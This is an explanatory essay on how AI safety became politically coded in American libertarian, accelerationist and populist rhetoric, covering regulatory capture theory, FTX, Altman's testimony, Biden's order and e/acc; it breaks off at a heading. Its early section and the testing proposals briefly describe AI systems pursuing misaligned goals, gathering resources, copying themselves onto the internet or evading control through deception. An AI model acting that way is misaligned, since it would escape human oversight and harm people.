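# How AI safety became coded in populist and libertarian political rhetoric

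## What AI safety is and how a policy issue becomes politically coded

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm that could result from people losing control of them. It began as a specialists' subject that was not clearly aligned with either American party. Between 2023 and 2026, many American libertarians, nationalists and accelerationists (people who want AI built as fast as possible) came to describe it as a cover for elite control, corporate advantage or left-wing ideology. Other populists, on the right and the left, also said an elite needed checking, but they meant the AI companies.

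### Three meanings of "safety"

Some of the dispute over AI safety comes from the term itself. It once referred to practical problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing, according to *Doomsday to Utopia*, ITPro Today's guide to Silicon Valley's AI factions. Its meaning has since broadened, and *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found no consensus on which research belongs to the field. Researchers tend to say that they want to prevent any kind of harm from AI, but in practice many of them use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems.

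That catastrophic sense covers two dangers. People might use AI to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or a system might escape human control. Those who worry about loss of control argue that as systems become more capable, they carry out longer sequences of actions with less supervision. Developers train them with rewards that only approximate what the developers want, so a system may end up with different goals. Resources help with almost any goal, they argue, so such a system would tend to gather them, and human interests could suffer. Researchers call matching a system's goals to human interests "alignment". NPR (2025) called people who think it is time to slow or stop AI development "AI Doomers", including Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics usually mean the label as an insult.

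Work on bias and discrimination starts instead from harms that automated systems already do, such as ranking women's résumés below men's. People in this tradition speak of "ethics" or "fairness" more often than of safety. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, treats these word choices as a clue to allegiance, with one camp talking of safety, another of ethics or integrity, and others of security or economics. But the camps are less separate than these terms suggest, and *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the split between "ethics" and "alignment" a false binary.

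The word "safety" also covers decisions about what a chatbot will say. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said its GPT-4 model refuses requests for violent content, encouragement of self-harm and adult content, among others. Altman did not think adult content was inherently harmful, but OpenAI refused all of it because it could not reliably separate out the harmful part. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing also shows senators pressing him about false election information. Social media companies had faced the same kind of decision for years, often under the heading "trust and safety", and had been accused of political censorship.

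These senses overlap in some cases. A rule that a chatbot must refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen both restricts content and guards against catastrophe. But a person can consistently want companies to test whether their models could help someone build weapons and want no rules about a chatbot's opinions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would put all of this work under one heading, so that people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. There are good reasons to set research priorities this way, but in politics a single heading means that anyone who dislikes one part of the work can object to all of it by name.

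### Political coding and elite cues

A position becomes politically coded when it comes to signal membership of one political camp, so that people judge the position by who holds it. Suppose a state legislator introduces a bill that would make companies test their largest AI models for help with biological weapons. A voter who has not read the bill hears a senator she trusts call it a censorship bill, and she forms an opinion of it from that remark. The remark is an elite cue, a signal from a trusted politician or commentator that shows followers where their side stands. If other politicians on her side repeat it, and the other party rallies to the bill in response, her neighbours will soon be able to guess her party from her view of model testing, even though the text of the bill has not changed. Her shortcut is reasonable, since few people have time to study such bills, but it is only as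 good as the senator's description.

Surveys show some sign of this process. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares German and American attitudes to four kinds of intervention in AI output, including one for safety and one to reduce bias. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than others to favour all four, which matched what their parties' leaders were saying. The study takes this as a sign that elite signals help shape opinion. That is plausible, but people also choose parties that already share their views, so the match cannot show whether leaders or supporters held these positions first. Party was also not the only influence, since women supported the interventions more than men did, most strongly for safety.

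Political coding matters because it changes what people do together. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), competing interpretations of AI become politically consequential when they create coalitions, policy demands and collective action. Coding can occur among lawmakers as well as voters, and *How new issues become polarized*, a 2026 article in *Policy & Internet*, examines whether this happens among state legislators.

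Disagreeing about a risk is different from disliking the people who warn of it. A person may think the danger of losing control of AI is tiny and still respect the scientists who worry about it. Political scientists call hostility towards the other political side "affective polarization", and it can change independently of people's opinions on the issues. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed policy issues they chose with AI chatbots that took either their own political side or the opposing one. Affective polarization fell by roughly five points when a chatbot from the other side unexpectedly agreed with them, and it also fell when a chatbot from their own side disagreed. Their attitudes to the issues did not shift.

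The experiment was about partisan conflict in general, so it cannot show how much of the hostility to AI safety is personal dislike. But it does give a reason to separate dislike of people from disagreement with their claims when reading political speech. For example, a politician who calls safety researchers a cult gives voters a reason to dislike them but no information about whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

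### Capture, populism, libertarianism and effective altruism

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, described one version, saying that agencies "usually get controlled by the people who they're supposed to be watching". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, described another, in which rules are so burdensome that only big companies can meet them, shutting out "the little players". An honest official enforcing a costly rule would produce this second version. The rule's supporters can also be sincere, as in what economists call the "Baptists and bootleggers" model, where sincere moralists and self-interested sellers back the same restriction.

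Populism is politics that sets a wronged people against a self-serving elite. Left-wing populists usually identify that elite as corporations and the rich, while right-wing populists more often mean officials, academics, journalists and liberal professionals. AI companies can fit either description. Introducing a June 2026 interview with Jasmine Sun, Qureshi describes "AI populists" as people who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power at everyone else's expense.

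Libertarians give priority to individual liberty and private property, and they want to limit the state's power to coerce. They therefore start with a presumption against regulation, whoever proposes it. Populists don't share that presumption, and many would gladly use the state against companies they distrust. The two groups can join in attacking a particular AI law as regulatory capture and still disagree completely about what should replace it.

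Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, it grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, with causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Some members, known as longtermists, give top priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe, which led them to AI. EA-linked donors have funded AI safety work for years and also have ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as focused on safety, had many EA connections among its early staff and funders, though neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective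 altruist.

### The collapse of FTX

The movement's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He said he went into finance because of "earning to give", the EA idea that a person can do good by taking a highly paid job and donating the proceeds. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that it had awarded $160 million by September. The fund gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million to Longview. Longview's advisers included the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded EA and also advised the fund.

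FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. According to a later summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute, prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at a hedge fund, Alameda Research. He was convicted of fraud. The Future Fund's staff and advisers resigned in the week of the bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded their grants. In the comments, Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, alleged that EA leaders had long known of concerns about Bankman-Fried's conduct, though not of fraud. A commenter who had left Alameda at the time in question called parts of that account inaccurate.

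MacAskill answered that effective altruists should reject the idea that the ends justify the means. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funded Open Philanthropy, was harsher. He wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged the unethical behaviour or given a convenient excuse for it.

FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, which drew on reporting by *The New York Times*. Of that, $500 million went to Anthropic, so the other organisations shared a little over $30 million. This funding has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but it can affect whether people trust those who say it is. It also gave later critics a true story involving a convicted fraudster, a philosophical movement and AI safety.

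### Altman's testimony and the extinction statement

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules they would make. Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, proposed a federal agency that would license every AI project beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw a licence. The agency would set safety standards, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit compliance. Fox News headlined its story *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

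When asked how to decide which models to regulate, Altman said the easiest method would be a compute threshold, which would apply legal duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as helping to create novel biological agents, but thought that would be harder to define. He thought start-ups, open-source developers and smaller-scale researchers should face lighter rules, and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

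The proposal appeared to burden Altman's own company, but a suspicious listener could think it would protect the company from competitors. When Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about corporate concentration, Altman said he expected only a relatively small number of companies to build the most advanced models. He saw danger in that, but also a benefit, because there would be fewer companies to watch. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, which was sympathetic to stronger limits on corporations, argued that the regulations Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured would be expensive to obey and would probably protect the leading firms from start-ups.

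In May 2023, the senators' positions on AI safety did not yet follow party lines. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, both wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. Welch likened AI systems to nuclear reactors. Hawley preferred to let injured people sue, and Kennedy worried that Congress would regulate a technology it did not understand. The industry was also divided. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, argued for regulating particular uses of AI through existing agencies.

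Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. They also included Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The scientists' names gave the warning authority, but the executives' names raised the awkward question of why people who thought their product might end humanity kept building it. Some in Silicon Valley had already questioned Elon Musk's motives that spring, suggesting that he backed a six-month pause in training the most powerful models because he wanted time to catch up.

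### Biden's order

President Joe Biden signed the first broad federal order on advanced AI on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, mainly required developers to report to the government. Companies building the most powerful general-purpose models had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished models against theft, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The order's definition of these models listed risks such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. The order did not create the licensing agency that Altman had described.

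Until the Commerce Department set a better test, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At that rate, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for general models. Few start-ups could have afforded that much computing, although a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper.

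The same order also named bias and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI, and made "advancing equity and civil rights" one of its principles, citing an earlier order on racial equity. Its section on synthetic content called for work on labelling and detecting AI-generated material and on preventing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, but set no rule about which political opinions a chatbot could express. Still, a reader who opposed the administration's policies on race or online speech would find weapons testing and loss of control in the same text as those policies, under the title "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy". President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

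### The positions and where they part

The resulting argument has more than two sides. McQue (2026) makes the same point about the wider debate over AI's promise and perils in *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Libertarian critics hold that safety rules protect large companies from competition. Accelerationists, including the online movement called effective accelerationism, fear that safety will become a reason for central control of the technology. The Trump administration has linked AI safety to a hostile ideology and to the danger of falling behind China. Populists on the right and left reply that the AI companies are the elite that needs restraint. Safety advocates deny that their warnings hide other motives.

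Much of this is a conflict of values, and evidence will not settle it. But the positions also depend on four questions of fact:

- Why do people warn about AI: from conviction, for money, or for power?
- Do AI safety laws favour large companies over small ones?
- Who spread the message that safety is a cover for something else, and who paid for it?
- Did voters and legislators take that message up?

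## The libertarian case that safety rules protect large companies

Before any AI safety law existed, libertarian critics expected such laws to protect established companies from new competitors. Economists had already described regulation having this effect in other industries, including airlines and trucking.

Libertarians who make this case argue that a company required to assess its models for dangerous abilities, hire an auditor and file reports will pay much the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company can spread the expense over far more revenue, so it suffers less than a small one, and its executives know this. If the rules also drive out rivals that can't afford to comply, the large company may end up richer even though its own costs have risen. On this view, when the head of a leading company asks Congress for regulation, as Sam Altman did in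 May 2023, the request shouldn't be seen as a sacrifice.

Mark Zuckerberg said openly in 2018, while facing hearings on social media, that a company as large as Facebook "inherently just has the resources" to follow extra rules, while a new, small one might struggle. Nick Gillespie recalled the remark in *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), published in Reason, the best-known libertarian magazine in the United States.

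### One fixed cost, two companies

Suppose a law makes every developer of AI models spend $3 million a year on risk assessments, outside audits and legal advice.

| | Start-up | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Profit before the law | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of compliance | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 30% | 0.03% |
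| Profit after the law | −$1 million | $1.997 billion |

The start-up now loses money and will close unless its investors are patient. Suppose its customers, and those of similar start-ups, move to the laboratory and raise the laboratory's revenue by 1%, or $100 million. At the same 20% profit margin, that adds $20 million in profit, compared with the $3 million the laboratory has spent. The laboratory's managers could sincerely dislike the paperwork and still prefer the law to no law.

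If complying with safety rules costs a company a fixed amount F plus v for each dollar of its revenue R, the company spends a share F/R + v of its revenue on compliance. Only F/R shrinks as the company grows, so the argument applies to costs that are the same for every company, but not to costs that rise in proportion to revenue.

Legislators can also exempt small companies from the fixed cost. If the hypothetical law exempted developers with revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing and the laboratory would still pay its $3 million. A company that grew past the threshold would have to start paying, but the cost would be at most 0.6% of its revenue. President Biden's 2023 order was closer to this version of the law, because its main reporting duty applied only above a very high compute threshold.

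### Stigler and Yandle on who wants regulation

The theory behind the suspicion comes largely from George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". Only the state can lawfully coerce people, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power: to get cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products, and fix prices.

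A barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing companies, whereas cash from the government attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, used the same board as a warning about AI in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Stigler argued that voters tolerate such arrangements because each has little reason to study the matter, while the industry has a great deal at stake.

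Stigler also offered evidence from truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened railways most. This pattern suggests capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, give safety as another possible explanation. Thinly populated states have long railway hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a government that cared only about safety might have set the same pattern of limits.

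Stigler's critics also think his phrase "as a rule" claims too much. Within a few years of the article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted new consumer and environmental rules over industry's objections. Stigler assumed that what helps an industry must hurt the public, but a rule can sometimes help both.

Stigler also found that small companies often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8%. Exempting start-ups from an AI law similarly favours small companies, so Stigler's theory does not imply that every rule will favour the biggest ones.

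Bruce Yandle explained how a rule that serves private interests can win public support. In 1976 he joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed regulations and expected to teach officials some economics. He was surprised that people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of those rules. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* compares this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because their legal competitors have to shut, and the two groups never need to meet. Regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer.

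Yandle wrote that alliances between bootleggers and Baptists work best where there is a broad public concern to address, and gave "the problem of alcohol" as his example, so he did not treat the Baptists' concern as imaginary. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his model "perhaps novel but crude".

### Andreessen casts the parts

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), brought this model into the AI debate with a 7,000-word essay on 6 June 2023, three weeks after Altman's testimony and one week after the extinction statement. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

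In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) moved the story from Sunday closing to national Prohibition in the 1920s. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed AI might destroy humanity; "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it", he said. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation produced a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and free open-source software. He predicted that the bootleggers would win, as he thought they usually do, and that the Baptists would be left wondering what had gone wrong. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic in 2025.

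Andreessen's main precedent was banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger. But several had already grown by buying failing rivals during the crisis, before the law passed, so their size does not show that the law made them larger.

Andreessen then blurred his own categories by writing that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, including staff at universities, think tanks and activist groups. By that standard, nearly everyone who studies AI risk for a living would be a suspected bootlegger. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, followed a link given as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

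Andreessen accepted that attacking motives was not enough, and he also argued about the danger itself. He wrote that a machine cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive, and that people who predict machines will kill have no testable hypothesis. The first point misses the usual worry, which is about systems that pursue badly specified goals, whether or not they have feelings about them. The second is a fairer challenge, because a warning that no observation could count against would be hard to use in making policy.

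He accepted one risk as real, that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and proposed to counter it by enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defence. He wanted companies of every size to build as fast as they could, with no government protection for the large ones and no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. In the essay, he also warned readers not to let "the thought police suppress A.I.", as Fortune (2023) reported, so they met the economic and censorship arguments together. He went much further in a manifesto published that October.

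### Little tech

In July 2024, the venture capitalist Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave the supposed victims of such rules a name when they published a "Little Tech Agenda", which described bad government policy as the greatest threat to start-ups. The name is clever because it needs much less explanation than Stigler's argument about barriers to entry. It puts small builders on one side and big companies and officials on the other, a contrast already familiar to populists.

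Investors and think tanks share this argument. Adam Thierer, probably the best-known libertarian writer on technology policy, repeated the saying that "paperwork favors the powerful" in 2025 testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, in which he also cited an a16z post called "The Precautionary Empire". Investors in start-ups have a financial reason to make the claim about paperwork, just as large laboratories may have a financial reason to ask for rules, but this does not make the claim wrong. The term "start-up" can also refer to anything from five people in a rented office to a company with billions of dollars to spend on computing.

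The little tech argument is strongest on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that sells access to its own models can find it hard to compete with free ones. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on open-weight models, the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within days. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign, though it said it opposed a ban. Masnick (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company wanted to ban everything that makes such models good.

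Andreessen's model predicts that a company would decline to defend its cheapest rivals, as this one did. The model explains the rest of the industry less well, because the big companies did not act as a single bootlegger. Nvidia, which is far larger than any start-up, took the start-ups' side because it sells chips to everyone.

### Permissionless innovation

Most libertarian writers would object to AI licensing even if it did nothing for large companies. Thierer worked at the Cato Institute and then, from 2010 to 2022, at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. There he developed the idea of "permissionless innovation", which holds that people should be free to try new things without prior approval. In a *Weekend Interview* published by the R Street Institute, the think tank where he now works, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which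 he calls the "mother, may I" approach. His test, according to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, is that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* adds that he would have the government encourage "soft law", meaning non-binding standards and guidance.

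One reason for this view is that officials know too little to write good rules in advance. Yandle gives the example of federal rules that put catalytic converters in cars to reduce pollution. The converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more, so drivers bought leaded petrol, which ruined the converters. Emissions ended up higher than if carmakers had slightly modified their engines instead. AI changes faster than cars do, and Winter and Bullock, who are not arguing for the libertarian position, agree that it will be unusually hard to regulate well. They point out that forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. But if the next models are impossible to predict, nobody can promise that they will be harmless.

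Delay also does harm, which is easy to overlook because the people harmed rarely know it. Reports on AI safety do not include the person who dies of a disease a year before a cure arrives. Stigler cited a finding that gas sold between states cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within one state, because of the expense and delay of federal review. The argument against delay is weaker when the possible harm is permanent, because a country may not recover from an engineered epidemic, while it can recover from getting a useful model six months late.

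Libertarians usually prefer liability law, which lets people sue whoever harmed them. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to be careful, and no official has to approve its product first. Careful companies also pay less, whatever their size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that liability alone would not ensure safety and that the country also needs regulation. Tosin Akintola quotes and criticizes him in Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026).

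Amodei has the stronger argument on this point, at least for the largest harms. Liability works well when a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, but much less well for a catastrophe. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so its owners have no financial reason to care about the last $99 billion. In the worst cases, there might be no court to sue in.

Libertarians object most to licensing because it lets an official refuse permission before anyone has done anything wrong. Amodei's plan would let the government block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk". He left that phrase undefined but asked for a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Akintola called the plan anticompetitive and was amazed that Amodei, of all people, could propose it. The Trump administration had already blocked some of Anthropic's models after the company objected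 to how the government used its technology. Thierer said in R Street's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026) that the administration's first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". Londoño warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Cato, 2026) that the state's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk.

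These events are good evidence for distrusting official discretion but poor evidence for the cartel theory, since the government was punishing a large company that had asked for regulation. Political revenge and capture need different remedies. A legislator worried about revenge would write narrow criteria, require public reasons and allow a quick appeal. A legislator worried about capture would exempt small developers and restrict the regulator's staff from taking industry jobs.

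### What follows from someone's gain

The libertarian case is partly right. Fixed costs weigh more on small companies, and a company may lobby for a rule because it would hurt its competitors. Anyone drafting an AI law should consider who will find it hardest to obey, and should not let the largest developers write it.

The argument goes wrong when people use it to dismiss the danger itself, because companies can profit from a rule that addresses a real danger. Bootleggers profited from laws that closed bars on Sundays, but drink still ruined some families. Andreessen partly conceded this when he wrote that bootleggers use Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". His model can help predict who will profit from a law, but finding out whether an AI system could help someone make a weapon requires testing the system.

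It is reasonable to be suspicious of a warning that benefits the person giving it. If a chief executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not he believed in it, because he benefits either way, his warning gives a listener no reason to change her view. In particular, it gives her no reason to become more confident that AI is safe. She should look for people with less to gain, and be just as wary of investors who call the danger absurd.

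In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies coordinate a global slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed. Rivals who agree to slow their output are acting like a cartel, and Amodei admitted that some of the coordination would be legally difficult. Akintola noted in Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The title's suggestion is fair, but a company that slows down alone will probably fall behind. Executives who sincerely feared AI and executives who wanted a cartel would both ask for a common rule, so we cannot infer their motives from the request.

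The harm one rule would do to small companies also doesn't justify having no rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, written for the left-leaning New Republic, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, and calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed. Small companies may even gain from a clear law. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, found mixed evidence on whether European technology rules had harmed innovation, but more consistent evidence that uncertainty about the rules deters investment, especially by smaller firms. Marar (2026), writing from the free-market side in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, reached a compatible view, arguing for one clear federal baseline because fifty sets of state rules would pile up costs.

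### Libertarians who argue about the danger itself

Some libertarian writing of 2026 has dropped the claim that the warnings are a sales tactic. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), thinks that many people inside the AI companies hold an "almost religious belief" in a coming superintelligence. In Yandle's terms, they would be Baptists. Petti still expects their policies to leave the technology in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly" and the public without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses.

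Petti also asks the right sort of questions about the danger, ones that someone could answer without knowing who pays whom. Petti asks whether AI could outdo people at every kind of task or will always be very good at some and very bad at others, and whether AI that builds better AI would really run out of control. Petti also asks whether something much cleverer than a human being could stay fixed on a destructive goal, and whether cleverness would be enough to overcome human resistance.

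Libertarian philosophy has room for taking AI risk seriously. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the classic defence of a minimal state, Robert Nozick allowed that a community may forbid very risky acts if it compensates the people the ban disadvantages. A developer who risks other people's lives without their consent is not respecting their individual rights. Thierer's own test would also permit a targeted law if, for example, experiments showed that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Libertarians who accept these points can still disagree with safety advocates about how strong the evidence must be and how early the law may act.

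In practice, these libertarian critics accept narrow rules but oppose broad government powers. In September 2026, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman criticized a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence, calling it a plan for comprehensive government control of advanced computing in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Two months later, after the midterm elections, Cato's Juan Londoño argued for a compromise in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026). He wrote that because the new Congress wanted heavy-handed regulation and the president could veto it, there was an opening for light-touch rules that address "core concerns" without sacrificing innovation.

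## The accelerationist case that safety means central control

While libertarians mostly object to what AI safety rules would do to competition, accelerationists worry more about who would control AI. They fear that governments and a few laboratories will use safety as a reason to keep the most powerful AI for themselves, and they think this would be more dangerous than the technology itself.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began among friends on Twitter. On 31 May 2022 one of them announced that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys", according to Know Your Meme, a reference site on internet culture. A day later Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist posting as Beff Jezos, wrote that the movement was what happens when engineers have had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's "gatekeepers and controllers". Verdon, who later founded the hardware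 start-up Extropic, made this complaint about central control almost a year before Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency, so it did not begin as a reaction to any particular safety law.

### Growth as a natural process

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive their philosophy from physics. They drew on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to capture and use more energy, and took it to mean that the universe favours whatever captures energy best, including living things. They saw intelligence as a faster version of the same process because it helps living things find resources. They also called capitalism a form of intelligence because it sends resources to useful companies and states, which they saw as larger organisms made of many people. Speeding all this up, they argued, would follow the "will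 of the universe".

The last step is the weak one, because a process can be natural and still be bad for people. A commenter on the post made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

The two founders also wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Verdon expects intelligence to move to other materials as it spreads to the stars. Anyone who cares whether humans survive has a reason to reject this view that is unrelated to wanting power. Language Log's *Effective X* quotes Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, as saying that effective altruists and e/acc supporters were "mostly the same people" and differ only on whether human extinction is a problem.

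### Why they want many competitors

The political argument is better and doesn't depend on the physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders argued that officials use simple models of a system too chaotic to predict, that information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below. A market with many competitors tries many things at once and can survive most of them being wrong.

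They supported this with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their summary, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose that half of an industry's output comes from firms growing by 10% a year and half from firms growing by 30%. The variance in growth rates is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.01, so the industry's average growth rate rises by about one percentage point a year as the faster firms' share of output grows. If every firm grew at the same rate, the average would not change. On this view, rules that make all developers behave alike slow progress.

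The same formula also poses a problem for accelerationists. Once the faster firms have 90% of the output, the variance is only 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0036, and it approaches zero as they take the rest. Competition reduces variety unless new firms keep adding to it. If few new firms can afford to train a leading model, an unregulated market could produce the concentration of power that accelerationists fear.

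### "Doomers" and "decels"

E/acc also gave its supporters an identity. DT Next's *The Automation Race*, a newspaper profile of the movement, quotes one member who wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Supporters put "e/acc" in their online profiles. Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* treated it as one of a series of identity labels adopted by technologists, one that came after effective altruism.

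Accelerationists called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. The first word suggests that a person's warnings come from a gloomy temperament, and the second that the person wants less progress. Neither word shows what policy a person supports, because both cover people who would halt AI development as well as people who would test a model for help with biological weapons and then allow its release.

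Verdon still talked this way in 2026, when he told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, that doomers want to "kill variance" because they can't live with uncertainty. He joked that when worried people approach him at parties, he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder. He also argued that people steer the world towards the futures they think about. Someone obsessed with engineered viruses may study how to make one, and it may then leak from the laboratory. This is a reasonable objection to creating dangerous things in order to study them, but a poor objection to checking whether an existing model is dangerous, because the model has the same abilities whether or not anyone checks.

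The movement's critics also wrote in terms of two camps. *The Religion of Techno Optimism*, an essay on the website Disconnect, criticized accelerationists for forcing everyone to choose between being a believer and an enemy, then described their future as one that "we should all want to stop". Verdon thought he was restoring a balance. He recalled that when he came to the San Francisco Bay Area, every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab".

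### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

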